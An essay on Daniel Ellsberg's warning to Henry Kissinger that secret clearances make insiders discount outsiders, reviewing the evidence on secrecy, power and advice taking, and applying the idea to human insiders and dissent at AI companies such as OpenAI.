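# Ellsberg's Warning to Kissinger About Secret Clearances, and Its Application to Insiders at AI Companies

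## What Ellsberg says he told Kissinger

In his 2002 memoir, *Secrets: A Memoir of Vietnam and the Pentagon Papers*, Daniel Ellsberg says he warned Henry Kissinger in the last week of December 1968 about how secret information would soon affect him. Ellsberg was an analyst of the Vietnam War, and Kissinger was about to become President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, a post that would give him access to whole categories of secrets he had never seen. Ellsberg told him that he would come to regard people without that access as fools, and would then stop learning from them.

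At least one discussion has since applied the passage to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Insiders there, meaning people with access to restricted information, see models and test results that even expert outsiders do not. Whether the warning applies to them depends first on what Ellsberg said and how reliable his account is.

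### The meeting at the Hotel Pierre

Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research body. He explained in Democracy Now!'s *The World's Most Dangerous Man* (2002) that RAND began with research for the US Air Force and later worked directly for the secretary of defense. In 1964 he joined the Pentagon as special assistant to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, and from 1965 to 1967 he was in Vietnam, at first for the State Department. By late 1968 insiders knew him as a critic of the war. Kissinger was a Harvard professor and a long-time adviser to the Republican politician Nelson Rockefeller.

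Ellsberg (2002) says in *Secrets* that he had already advised Kissinger in Saigon in October 1965, when Kissinger was visiting as a consultant to the American ambassador and asked how to inform himself quickly. Ellsberg told him to skip the official briefings and never to interview anyone in front of that person's boss. He should find people who had spent years in the country and spoke Vietnamese, see them alone, and ask each for more names, especially Vietnamese ones. As far as Ellsberg had heard, Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, did none of this on his trips, and his own embassy and generals misled him as a result. Ellsberg was impressed that Kissinger took the advice, because other visitors had not. On 8 November 1968, three days after Nixon's election, Kissinger told an audience at RAND that nobody in Vietnam had taught him more than Ellsberg. In the same talk he called Nixon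 unfit to be president, though he accepted a job from Nixon a few weeks later.

Kissinger then asked RAND for a study of the options in Vietnam for his first National Security Council meeting in January, and RAND's president put Ellsberg in charge of it. According to *Kissinger and Ellsberg in Vietnam* (Bass, 2021), Ellsberg and a colleague flew to New York on Christmas Day and spent two days briefing Kissinger at the Hotel Pierre, which Nixon and Kissinger were using as an office between the election and the inauguration. Kissinger struck out any plan for unilateral withdrawal and asked for a strategy that would win, which Ellsberg thought impossible. The chapter of the memoir is titled "To the Hotel Pierre". Ellsberg gave the warning during these briefings, at the end of a morning's talk, when Kissinger seemed in no hurry to finish.

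### Clearances above top secret

Ellsberg began by acknowledging that Kissinger had handled top secret papers for years as a consultant. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, and in the 2010s the US Director of National Intelligence counted between four and a little over five million people as eligible for one. Ellsberg was talking about special clearances, which are narrower. Each gives permission to see one restricted category of secrets, held more closely than ordinary top secret material, and sometimes the clearance's existence is itself secret. He told Kissinger to expect fifteen or twenty of them.

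Ellsberg explained the system in a later book, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), in a passage that Mallory transcribed for an online forum in *Above Top Secret*. In the early 1960s, one special clearance, Talent, covered photographs from the U-2 spy plane. Another, Keyhole, covered reconnaissance satellites, and a third covered intercepted signals. Briefers told people who held all three that they now had every clearance there was. This was a cover story, but almost all of them believed it. Further clearances covered operations, such as decisions about how to use the U-2, and people with only the first three did not know these existed. Ellsberg says he received a dozen of these operational clearances in 1964 and 1965.

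Under strict secrecy rules, an official who wanted to discuss such material with a colleague but wasn't sure the colleague had access was supposed to leave the table, call a control office to check, and change the subject if the answer was no. Anyone who let a secret slip lost access within minutes and was no longer among the people whose opinions counted. Ellsberg writes that hundreds or thousands of people could know a secret for decades without a leak.

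Some of the forum members who replied to Mallory object to the word "higher". They point out that special clearances are parallel compartments, each covering its own subject. One member, an engineer who worked on such programmes in the 1980s, recalls that his boss had the better general clearance but still did not know what the engineer was working on. The correction is fair, and it matters to the warning because someone with access to fifteen compartments still cannot see everything, and may be an outsider to a sixteenth without knowing it.

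### The speech

The memoir presents the speech as a direct quotation of more than five hundred words. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* reprints all but the ending. Ellsberg opened by saying he wished someone had told him the same thing years earlier. He said he had held a number of these clearances and had watched other people get theirs.

Kissinger would first feel exhilarated at having so much new information all at once. Almost as quickly, he would feel like a fool. For years he had studied and criticised presidents' decisions without suspecting that the presidents had information he had never heard of, which must have influenced them in ways he could not guess. He had also spent a decade around officials and consultants who had access to this information, and he would be stunned by how well they had hidden it.

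That feeling would last about two weeks. By then he would be used to reading the intelligence every day, and he would forget that he had ever been without it. He would notice only that he had it and most people did not, and he would think those people were fools.

It would then take Kissinger two or three years to learn that the secret information leaves out a great deal, is often inaccurate, and can mislead a reader as badly as the *New York Times* can. Ellsberg worried that until then an insider would learn nothing from outsiders, and he gave two reasons.

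Ellsberg warned, among other things, that secret clearances make it hard to listen to people who don't have them. While an outsider talks, the insider keeps wondering what the outsider would advise if he knew the same secrets, and whether that advice would be completely different. The question is sensible, since a secret fact sometimes does overturn good advice, but the insider has to ask it about every speaker and every recommendation, and he can seldom answer it. Ellsberg said this exercise is so torturous that people give it up and stop listening, and that he had seen this in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. This is an extreme case of discounting, which means giving a person's advice less weight, here because the person lacks certain information.

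The other reason is that an insider has to lie to hide what he knows. He goes into each conversation thinking about what he wants the outsider to believe. In effect he has to manipulate the outsider, and he gives up trying to assess what the outsider says. This applies even to an insider who thinks highly of the outsider, because he has the same secrets to protect. Ellsberg told Kissinger that he could eventually become "something like a moron", unable to learn from most people in the world, even in areas where they had much more experience than he did.

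He finished by comparing secret information of this kind to the potion that the enchantress Circe, in the *Odyssey*, gave to the shipwrecked men who reached her island. It turned them into swine, and they lost human speech and could not help one another find the way home. The comparison goes a little further than the rest of the speech, which described a problem between insiders and outsiders, because here even the insiders cannot help each other.

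By Ellsberg's account, Kissinger listened soberly and did not interrupt. He did not seem to find the speech patronising, though Ellsberg had feared he would. Ellsberg still thought it was too early for Kissinger to take it in, because "he didn't have the clearances yet."

### How reliable the account is

Ellsberg published the speech 34 years after he gave it. Nobody remembers five hundred words of conversation exactly for that long, so the quotation can't be verbatim. He adds that he had thought the speech through beforehand and had long hoped to give it to someone about to enter the world of secret clearances. People remember a prepared argument better than a remark, which makes his account more reliable. But the preparation also makes it easier for him to confuse what he said with what he had planned to say, or with a version he polished afterwards.

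The evidence for the meeting is stronger than the evidence for the warning. Bass recounts the two days at the Pierre and most of the other dealings between the two men, but does not mention the warning. The RAND colleague who made the trip might have heard it, but the passage mentions only Ellsberg and Kissinger. A note made at the time, or an account from Kissinger or the colleague, would be better evidence than any inference from the text.

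There is some evidence that Ellsberg held similar views long before 2002. Bass quotes an interview with the broadcaster Studs Terkel, published in 1972, in which Ellsberg describes the men he had worked for at the Pentagon as addicted to the secret information that crossed their desks, and aware that one wrong move could cut them off from it. Bass also reports that in 1964 Ellsberg had so many cables on Vietnam to read that he began reading only the secret ones, then only the top secret ones, then only the compartmented ones. In the lines Bass quotes from the Terkel interview, Ellsberg does not say that insiders stop listening, and he does not mention Kissinger. Still, the interview makes it less likely that he invented the whole theme for the memoir.

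*Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's mostly admiring review of the book, challenges Ellsberg's account more directly. The reviewer thinks Ellsberg's understanding of his relations with other people is open to question, and gives an example from the weeks before the Pierre meeting. Kissinger had approved Ellsberg as head of the options study, with one worry about his "discretion". Ellsberg writes that this astonished him because nobody had questioned his discretion in ten years. Yet earlier in the memoir he describes telling a State Department official in 1964 about a highly restricted series of cables. McNaughton said he had been told to fire Ellsberg, but let him off with a warning because he was new. The next year Ellsberg opened a binder marked for McNaughton's eyes only, after McNaughton had told him not to, and McNaughton moved him to another office.

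The reviewer has a point, but it is weaker than it may seem. Ellsberg reported both incidents himself, so he was not hiding what he had done. He misjudged how it had looked to others. If his account of the warning has the same weakness, the parts to doubt are his claims that Kissinger listened soberly, took no offence and could not yet understand. His claim that he gave Kissinger roughly this warning depends much less on judging what Kissinger was thinking.

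### What happened afterwards

Kissinger kept using Ellsberg after taking office. In March 1969, Bass writes, Kissinger brought Ellsberg to Washington for a month to work on a 500-page survey of what every agency in the war was doing. That month Nixon and Kissinger began secretly bombing Cambodia, which Ellsberg found out only later.

They met again in the summer of 1970 at San Clemente, Nixon's estate in California. On his first visit there, Ellsberg came as another man's guest, and Kissinger sent him to eat with an aide at the other end of the house. After two more appointments fell through, Ellsberg got in to see Kissinger and gave him a page predicting that Nixon's policy would lead to slow troop reductions, threats, further invasions, and deception of the public. Kissinger drummed his fingers on the table and said he did not want to discuss policy.

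The talk then turned to the Pentagon Papers, a 7,000-page top secret history of American decision-making in Vietnam from 1945 to 1968, which McNamara had commissioned and Ellsberg had helped to write. Ellsberg had been secretly photocopying it since October 1969. The *New York Times* began to publish it in June 1971, and in 1973 a judge dismissed the criminal case against him because of government misconduct. At San Clemente, Ellsberg asked Kissinger whether he had read it. Kissinger said no and asked, "Do we really have anything to learn from this study?" He added that decisions were made very differently now. Ellsberg brought up Cambodia, and Kissinger answered that the reasons for it had been very complicated. Ellsberg replied that every rotten decision of the past twenty years had had complicated reasons, and usually the same ones.

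Kissinger proposed another meeting in Washington, but that meeting and the next two fell through, and Ellsberg stopped calling. In January 1971, at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ellsberg asked Kissinger from the audience how many Indochinese the administration's policy would kill in the next twelve months. Kissinger asked what alternatives Ellsberg proposed. Ellsberg repeated his question, and after a long silence the student chairing the session ended it.

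Kissinger's response at San Clemente seems to fit Ellsberg's warning only in part. He had been in office for about a year and a half, less than the two or three years that Ellsberg said an insider takes to learn the limits of his secrets. His remark about complicated reasons also sounds as if he thought Ellsberg was in no position to judge. But the study he dismissed was itself top secret and drew on the government's own files, so he was dismissing the experience of earlier insiders. The reason he gave was that his administration worked differently, and people without special clearances can be overconfident in the same way. He also had ordinary grounds for caution with Ellsberg, a known critic whose discretion he had doubted since 1968. He may even have been pretending not to know the study, since Bass reports that he had consulted on it in its first month and had a copy in his White House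 safe.

Bass takes much of the San Clemente and MIT scenes from an interview Ellsberg gave to *Rolling Stone*, so they are not independent support for the memoir. The second half of the warning, about managing what outsiders believe, has better evidence. The bombing of Cambodia was secret, and Kissinger kept it from a consultant who was surveying the war for him at the time. But Kissinger's job required him to keep the secret, and doing so does not show that he had stopped weighing what the consultant said.

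## Does secret information make people stop listening?

Kissinger's behaviour at San Clemente is a single case, and he had several possible reasons for brushing Ellsberg off. Ellsberg meant the warning to apply to almost anyone who receives special clearances, though, so evidence about other people bears on it too. The warning makes four claims, and any of them could be true without the rest:

- Insiders overrate secret information.
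- They discount outsiders' advice more than they should.
- Because insiders have to conceal what they know, they end up manipulating outsiders when they talk to them.
- Experience corrects the overrating, but takes years to do it.

### Rating information higher because it is secret

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people think information is better when they believe it is secret. *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a news report reposted on a political forum, describes two of them. In one, 97 Americans recruited online played a State Department adviser. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each of four foreign politicians, then judged whether the United States should support him. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told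 the others the opposite. On a scale from one to five, support averaged 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were called secret and 3.01 when the favourable ones were.

In the next experiment, 56 students read two real government papers from 1995 about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. The papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, argued opposite sides. Each student believed that one of them had once been secret. Students who believed this of the National Security Council paper rated its quality 8 out of 11 on average, while those who thought it had always been public rated it 6.89. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports a smaller gap for the same experiment, 7.46 against 6.93, probably because those averages cover both papers.

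The last experiment used a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' account, quoted in Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013), people who believed the memo had been secret found it more accurate and useful. They also thought the government had acted more wisely in relying on it.

So the effect exists, at about half a point to one point on these scales, but it is less clear whether it is a mistake. In a comment on Richey's article, Dick Heuer objected that a preference for secret information is a bias only if that information is usually worse. Readers of Schneier's post offered sensible reasons for the preference. Officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read their work, and the author of a secret paper can draw on both public and secret sources. If a reader knows nothing else about a document, its secrecy stamp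 is a reasonable clue to its quality. The stamp is a poor clue when officials classify too much, or when the reader could check the content but relies on the stamp anyway.

The participants were also very unlike Kissinger, who had studied foreign policy for years. They had no clearances, and the researchers chose obscure subjects so that few people would already have opinions about them. The results support the claim that people overrate secret information. They don't test the claim that people discount advice from those who haven't seen it, because no participant had to weigh a secret paper against such advice. There is some sign of a similar preference for secret information inside government. The National Intelligence University (2021) describes a US intelligence community founded on secrecy, with that outlook running through its whole culture, but a habit of working in secret is weaker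 evidence than a measured error in judgement.

### When an outsider's advice still counts

Overrating secret information would matter less if insiders still listened to people who know things they don't. An invented example shows what they can lose by not listening.

Suppose an official is judging a plan to win over a rural district. He starts by thinking success and failure equally likely. Then he reads secret reports that favour success by 4 to 1, meaning that he would be four times as likely to see such reports if the plan were going to succeed as if it were going to fail. On those reports alone, the chance of success is 80%. An outsider who has worked in the district for years expects the plan to fail. Her field experience favours failure by 6 to 1, and it is independent of the secret reports. The official can combine the evidence by multiplying the odds of success:

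1/1 × 4/1 × 1/6 = 4/6

Odds of 4 to 6 are a 40% chance of success. If he ignores her, he puts the chance at 80% and probably approves a plan that is more likely to fail than succeed. If he has also overrated the reports, and they should count only 2 to 1 in the plan's favor, the right figure is 25% and his error is even larger.

Ellsberg's insider keeps asking himself what the outsider would say if she knew what he knows. In this case he doesn't need the answer, because he has read the reports and only has to add her evidence to his own. If she read them too, she would reach the same 40%.

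Now suppose she expects failure only because she believes the provincial governor opposes the plan, and the secret reports prove that he supports it. Her opinion then adds nothing, so the official is right to stay at 80%. Here he does need to answer the question, because the answer determines whether he should count her 6 to 1 in full or ignore it.

He can often find out by asking why she expects failure, without mentioning the reports. Her reasons may be mixed. If her experience in the villages accounts for 3 to 1 and her belief about the governor for 2 to 1, he should keep the first and discard the second. The odds are then 4 to 3, a chance of about 57%.

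Ellsberg's problem is more manageable than he suggested if insiders ask outsiders for their reasons. An insider who hears only a conclusion, such as "this will fail", has to guess whether the outsider would still reach it knowing the secret. If the insider also hears the reasons, he can check each one against what he knows. But an outsider may be unable to explain a judgement that comes from long experience, and a pointed question from the insider could give the secret away.

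### Power and advice

The example shows that discounting what outsiders say can do harm, but not that insiders do it too much. The closest experiments are about power, which Kissinger was about to gain along with his clearances.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, ran four of them. In the first, 107 students guessed the weights of people in three photographs, with a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. They then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or a trip to the supermarket. Afterwards they saw the photographs again, this time with another person's guesses, and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the advice:

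weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and 1 means the student adopted it completely. The advice was always within 5% of the true weight. Students who had written about having power ignored it on 65.6% of their judgements, compared with 34.2% for those who had written about the supermarket.

The next two experiments varied the adviser's skill. In one, 132 students guessed the value of coins in jars, and some of them heard that their adviser had practised ten times with feedback. In the other, 199 students guessed weights again, with an adviser who was either average or in the top 5%. The table gives the share of judgements in which students ignored the advice altogether.

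| Adviser | Students who recalled having power | Students who recalled being under someone's power |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant (experiment 1) | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| No practice (experiment 2) | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Ten practice rounds (experiment 2) | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Average performer (experiment 3) | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Top 5% (experiment 3) | 56.0% | 6.7% |

Students who felt powerless listened more to better advisers, but students who felt powerful did not. This resembles Ellsberg's fear that Kissinger would fail to learn even from people with far more experience. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the second experiment (p = 0.056) and easily met it in the third. Students who felt powerful also reported feeling more competitive when their adviser was an expert, and more competitive students were more confident in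 their own guesses.

In the fourth experiment, all 202 participants, adults this time, recalled having power. Those who expected to compete with their adviser ignored experts on 38.7% of judgements, and those who expected to cooperate ignored them on 15.1%. So people who feel powerful can still take advice, at least from someone they expect to cooperate with.

Gino's involvement is a reason for caution about this paper. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes concerns about the wider body of her co-authored work, and a group of her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors to collect information on where the data for each joint paper came from. Those concerns do not show that anything is wrong with this paper's four experiments, but they make independent results more valuable. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*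 (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), which Gino did not co-author, had already found in four studies that people with more power took less advice. Greater confidence explained the link, and in the fourth study the more powerful participants were also less accurate.

Neither team tested the effect of secrecy. In the experiments by Tost and colleagues, the adviser and the student looked at the same pictures, so the student had no reason to suspect that the adviser lacked some decisive fact. If Kissinger stopped listening after January 1969, these results suggest that his new rank alone could have caused it. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to give some people only secret information and others only power.

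### Forecasters without classified access

Forecasting tournaments are closer to Ellsberg's subject, because they compare insiders and outsiders on real events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers in the early 2010s to estimate the probability of political events around the world. US intelligence analysts with classified information forecast many of the same events in an internal prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. Goldstein and colleagues (2015) found that the project's combined forecasts were more accurate than the analysts' market. In the popular version of this result, amateurs beat professionals who had secret information by 30%.

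Critics of that version point out that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The project used a statistical formula that gave more weight to volunteers with good records and moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecasts were combined only through a market price. Some of the gap may come from the formula, so the 30% is a poor guide to how a typical volunteer would do against a typical analyst.

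The market may also be a poor measure of the analysts' ordinary work, which is mostly written assessments. Other researchers had claimed that the market's forecasts were more accurate than traditional analysis. If so, anyone who beat the market would presumably have beaten the assessments too. But Mandel (2019), who has himself criticised traditional intelligence analysis, thinks readers should be somewhat sceptical of that claim.

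Even with these corrections, the comparison is evidence against a strong faith in secret information. If classified information gave analysts a decisive advantage on these questions, the volunteers should have lost clearly, however the organisers combined their forecasts. But many of the questions were about elections, wars and treaties, on which there is plenty of public evidence. Secret information probably helps more with questions like the range of a new missile. The comparison also shows only that outsiders had something to offer the analysts, not whether the analysts had stopped listening to them.

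### Concealment

Ellsberg's claim about manipulation concerns the duty to keep secrets, whatever the insider thinks of the outsider. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024), in *Secrets at work*, found that keeping an organisation's secrets divides the people who must keep them from everyone else. The keepers felt isolated but also higher in status. The sense of status fits Ellsberg's description of insiders who come to see others as fools, though people can feel important without holding others in contempt.

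How often an insider has to hide something varies a good deal. People think about their personal secrets far more often than they have to conceal them in conversation. An official who discusses his own subject with an expert outsider will have to conceal things more often than people with personal secrets do. He can reduce the need by asking questions and saying little, much as Ellsberg had advised Kissinger to do in Saigon. An official who lets a Vietnamese schoolteacher talk for an hour about her province need not mislead her about anything.

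The difficulty is greater when the outsider wants a debate. When Ellsberg wrote his survey of the war in March 1969, he could have made better recommendations if he had known about the bombing of Cambodia, but Kissinger could not correct him without revealing it. An insider in that position can still learn from the outsider's evidence, but even if he never lies, he can't test his own reasoning by explaining it and hearing the objections. Ellsberg's word "manipulate" seems right for some of these conversations but too strong for many others.

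### Learning the limits of secrets

The claim that insiders need two or three years to learn the limits of secret information rests on Ellsberg's own experience and what he saw in his colleagues. None of the experiments followed anyone for that long. Slow learning is plausible, because an insider can only lower his opinion of a source after finding out that it was wrong, and secrecy makes errors harder to discover. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* argues that when agencies withhold reports compiled entirely from public sources, fewer people can find the mistakes in them.

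Experience may not fully protect readers from overvaluing secret information. One commenter on Schneier's post says that writers in intelligence agencies routinely add an unnecessary piece of highly classified material to make a document seem special, and that this works even on readers who know the trick. The anecdote is unsupported, but it describes experienced readers, whom the experiments left out.

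Insiders who learn that secret information is often wrong still have to keep it secret. If Ellsberg was right about concealment, it remains an obstacle to listening for as long as they hold their clearances, so what they learn over two or three years would solve only part of the problem.

### Do secret organisations get worse?

Ellsberg was describing individuals, but the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay for the Foresight Institute, that secrecy harms whole projects in a similar way. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. Critics inside a secret project can't call on outside experts for support, so the side with more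 political strength tends to win, even if both sides use technical language.

Kantrowitz thought secrecy does more damage the longer it lasts. Without outside scrutiny, people get away with waste and self-serving decisions, and new projects inherit their habits. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret, but he thought it succeeded because its scientists brought standards from open institutions and finished before those standards wore away. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had objected to open research on cryptography because a few mathematicians without access to its secrets might discover methods that other countries' secret programmes had missed. Kantrowitz used this as an argument against secrecy, asking whether America's own secret programmes might have missed such methods too.

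The Intercept (2015) makes a harsher version of the argument, that officials who hide their mistakes behind secrecy get promoted over more capable colleagues. Its example is Dusty Foggo, a senior CIA official who pleaded guilty to fraud in 2008. Corrupt officials also rise in open agencies, and one case can't show whether secret agencies have more of them.

The main argument against Kantrowitz is that old secret organisations don't seem to have decayed. The NSA, the military research agency DARPA and the large defence contractors did secret work for decades, and they were not obviously worse at it in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, years before anyone published it. This evidence is rough, because growing budgets could have hidden a decline and nobody knows how the same agencies would have done in the open.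 But the burden of proof is on Kantrowitz, who claims that the damage accumulates, and his essay gives few concrete cases.

Secrecy may even help with some kinds of work. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, built a mathematical model of a researcher with a risky idea and a manager who would take the blame if it went wrong. In an open agency the manager refuses even a small trial, but in a secret one the researcher can run the trial without telling the manager and return with evidence if it works. The paper uses the model to explain both CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control.

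The model is about how new ideas are first tested, while Kantrowitz worried mainly about how bad ideas survive. Both can be right, and MKULTRA is an example of what can happen when they are. Even if the decay is doubtful, people in a secret project still have fewer outsiders to tell them they are wrong. That disadvantage may stay the same from year to year, and an agency could reasonably decide that the benefits of secrecy outweigh it.

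## How the passage spread and reached AI discussions

Ellsberg was talking about government officials, but people have since quoted his speech in arguments about foreign policy, computer security and, in one known case, an AI company. Much of its spread online began in February 2010, when the blogger Kevin Drum copied out most of it for Mother Jones. Four writers who quoted or discussed it over the next five years all referred to his post. None of them mentioned *The Most Dangerous Man in America*, a 2009 documentary about Ellsberg.

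### Bloggers and security engineers

Drum posted the speech because someone had just heard Ellsberg speak at a conference, where the story apparently came up. He called it one of his favourite Ellsberg stories, and the only lesson he drew was in his title, about the limits of knowledge. Global Dashboard's *How intelligence clearance turns you into a moron* (2010) repeated his extract without comment. Its title presents becoming a moron as the normal result of clearance, whereas Ellsberg had warned Kissinger of the danger of becoming something like one.

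In *the priesthood of secrecy* (2010), a blogger who had held clearances for several decades agreed with the passage, though they found the memoir self-serving. In their first government job, the blogger wrote a paper that their boss thought worth sending to several embassies. The boss then classified it, so the blogger could not read it until their clearance came through. The blogger also thought that many officials trusted classified information even when public information contradicted it. This is some support for Ellsberg's claim that insiders overrate secrets, and unlike the participants in the secrecy experiments, the blogger was an experienced insider. But it is one person's impression, and the blogger named no decision that went wrong as a result.

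The speech had reached network engineers by September 2013, when Williams (2013) sent a link to Drum's post to a network operators' mailing list. Newspapers had by then been publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance for three months. In a second message, Williams quoted only the last paragraph of the warning, about lying to outsiders and becoming unable to learn from them. He concluded that the politicians with enough clearances to strike the best balance would not listen to engineers, even about engineering, and that security engineers had to treat this as a constraint.

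This view is gloomier than Ellsberg's, since he presumably warned Kissinger because he thought a warning might help. It also goes beyond the evidence, since even people who felt powerful in the advice experiments took some advice. Engineers who assume officials can't listen also have little reason to explain anything to them.

The speech next came up in an argument over whether North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures in late 2014. The US government said it had, but some security specialists doubted this, partly because the government kept some of its evidence secret. In *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets*, posted in January 2015, a blogger with training as a military intelligence officer used the speech to argue that a secrecy stamp is no reason to believe or disbelieve a report. The stamp is there to keep the report from an adversary, and readers have to decide whether they trust the people who produced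 it. The blogger quoted Ellsberg but still sided with the insiders, and had repeated the label "Sony truther" for the doubters, which one reader found offensive.

The blogger mistakenly set the conversation with Kissinger at a party, but also pointed out that the warning could apply to any information that isn't public. That point matters more for AI, because companies have plenty of such information.

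### What the short versions leave out

Drum stopped before the comparison with Circe's potion, and the people who reprinted his extract left it out too. Williams also cut the part about the limits of secret information. Someone who reads only the paragraph Williams quoted could conclude that insiders know best and that their only fault is not listening. This omission makes insiders seem better informed than Ellsberg thought they were, and less able to improve.

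The whole speech, including the Circe ending, appeared in 2015 on a forum popular with rationalists, an online community interested in how to reason well. Many rationalists worry about AI. One reader replied that the speech made them feel even more like a pawn. Insiders' failure to help one another, which comes up only in the Circe ending, was later the main subject when the same forum discussed OpenAI.

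### The discussion of OpenAI

A participant in that discussion passed on two sets of quotations that people had been sharing in a private chat group. One was from Ellsberg's speech, again without the parts about the limits of the information and Circe. The other was from a 1968 *Atlantic* article by James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House. Thomson tried to explain how the United States had gone so wrong in Vietnam. The government had pushed its experts aside but still had doubters inside it, and he described two ways those doubters lost influence.

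Thomson called one of these the domestication of dissenters. A doubter wants to stay in the group and everyone else wants a clear conscience, so the group makes the doubter feel at home. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to question the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball presumably felt he had done his duty, the others felt they had given the opposing view a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he felt accepted too when his boss at the White House called him his favourite dove. He also acknowledged that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner.

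The "effectiveness" trap discourages officials from objecting in the first place. An official's effectiveness is the mixture of training, style and connections that makes colleagues take him seriously, and he can lose it by objecting too often. So he gives way on today's issue to keep some influence over tomorrow's. He doesn't resign either, because then he would have no influence at all. Thomson thought this was especially true in the United States, where an official who resigns has no seat in parliament from which to keep arguing. Each of these decisions may be sensible, but the same reasoning applies to every issue, so an official can follow it for years without ever reaching an issue for which he will risk his influence.

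A former OpenAI employee replied that this was "totally going on at OpenAI" and, he expected, at other companies trying to build human-level AI. When another participant asked which quotation he meant, he said Thomson's, though he added that as secrecy increased, Ellsberg's effect "might set in as well."

He had felt the pressure himself. He thought former colleagues would remember him as outspoken, yet he had often kept quiet about things that seemed true and important because he didn't want to cause conflict or lose credibility. He gathered from conversations with others that many of them felt the pressure more strongly. He described dissenters who offer polite, reserved versions of their criticisms and feel good about having fought, while the majority listens patiently and then finds a reason to go ahead as planned. He found it hard to say how large the effect was. He suggested, without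 much confidence, that regular anonymous surveys might help.

This is first-hand evidence that something like the effectiveness trap affected at least one person at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the company, and his remark about other companies was a guess. He mentioned the effect Ellsberg warned about, that insiders stop listening to outsiders, only as something that might come later, so his account hardly supports that warning.

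Ball and Thomson had access to secrets themselves, so their colleagues could not dismiss them for lacking secret information. Thomson's problem can therefore arise in an organisation with no secrets, but it is more serious if Ellsberg was right. Insiders who stop listening to outsiders have to rely on criticism from their colleagues, and Thomson gives reasons to expect that criticism to be too mild.

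Another participant objected that Thomson never says in the passage what goes wrong. Read literally, it describes some people who disagreed, went to meetings and felt comfortable there. The participant could only guess that Thomson thought public resignations would have done more good, or that he was just explaining why so few people dissented in public. The objection is a good one, because when a group listens politely to a dissenter and then overrules him, an observer would have trouble telling whether it listened only as a formality or considered his argument and found it weak.

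Someone else suggested that warnings get weaker each time someone passes them on. Suppose an expert with inside information thinks a project will probably kill everyone. He expects that saying so would make him sound insane, so he calls it a huge problem instead. The friend he tells thinks he is a bit obsessed, and reports to the organisation that there is a problem. The organisation concludes that it needs to write a justification for going ahead. Everyone feels that the process worked, but the warning has changed nothing. The participant claimed that a blunt public post would have led to less self-deception, but not that it would have had a better result.

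A company could test this explanation by comparing what the expert first wrote with the summary the decision-makers received. If the summary was much milder, they overruled the expert without having heard the original argument.

This is the only known discussion that clearly applies Ellsberg's speech to an AI company. No others have turned up, including from 2025 and 2026, so the comparison is not common. In this discussion, the person who had worked at the company thought Thomson's article was the better description.

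### A different lesson from Ellsberg's son

Ellsberg's name also comes up in AI debates because he leaked the Pentagon Papers. In late 2025, Shapira interviewed Ellsberg's son Michael for more than two hours on the podcast Doom Debates, in an episode titled *Facing AI Doom, Lessons from Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers)*. They discussed the duty to disclose, and Shapira noted that Snowden had credited the 2009 documentary about Ellsberg as an inspiration. Neither mentioned the speech to Kissinger, although Michael had edited *Secrets*.

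Michael Ellsberg argues that people at an AI company owe the public a warning if internal estimates show much more danger than their chief executive admits. Because the technology could affect everyone, he does not think the company can treat the matter as its own business. He draws on the experience of his father, Daniel Ellsberg, who started at the Pentagon in August 1964, on the day of a reported attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Within days, Michael says, his father and many others there knew that the public was hearing a false account, and the country went to war based on it. Later, officials told the public that another 100,000 troops would be enough, while the hawks among them wanted 500,000.

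Michael does not claim that his father held any view on AI. Daniel Ellsberg, who died in 2023, told him AI wasn't his field and was not much impressed when Michael showed him a chatbot. Michael puts the chance that everyone dies at 99% if anyone builds an AI smarter than humans in nearly every domain. The duty he describes depends on the gap between what insiders believe and what the company tells the public, not on his estimate. An insider who put the risk at 5% would have the same duty if the chief executive was calling it zero.

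He also says that anyone who thinks they are building something with even a 10% chance of ending humanity should stop, take a pay cut if necessary, and speak out. He accepts that the company would replace them, but thinks doing so would still help by changing public opinion, because people believe insiders who give up millions of dollars to say they are frightened.

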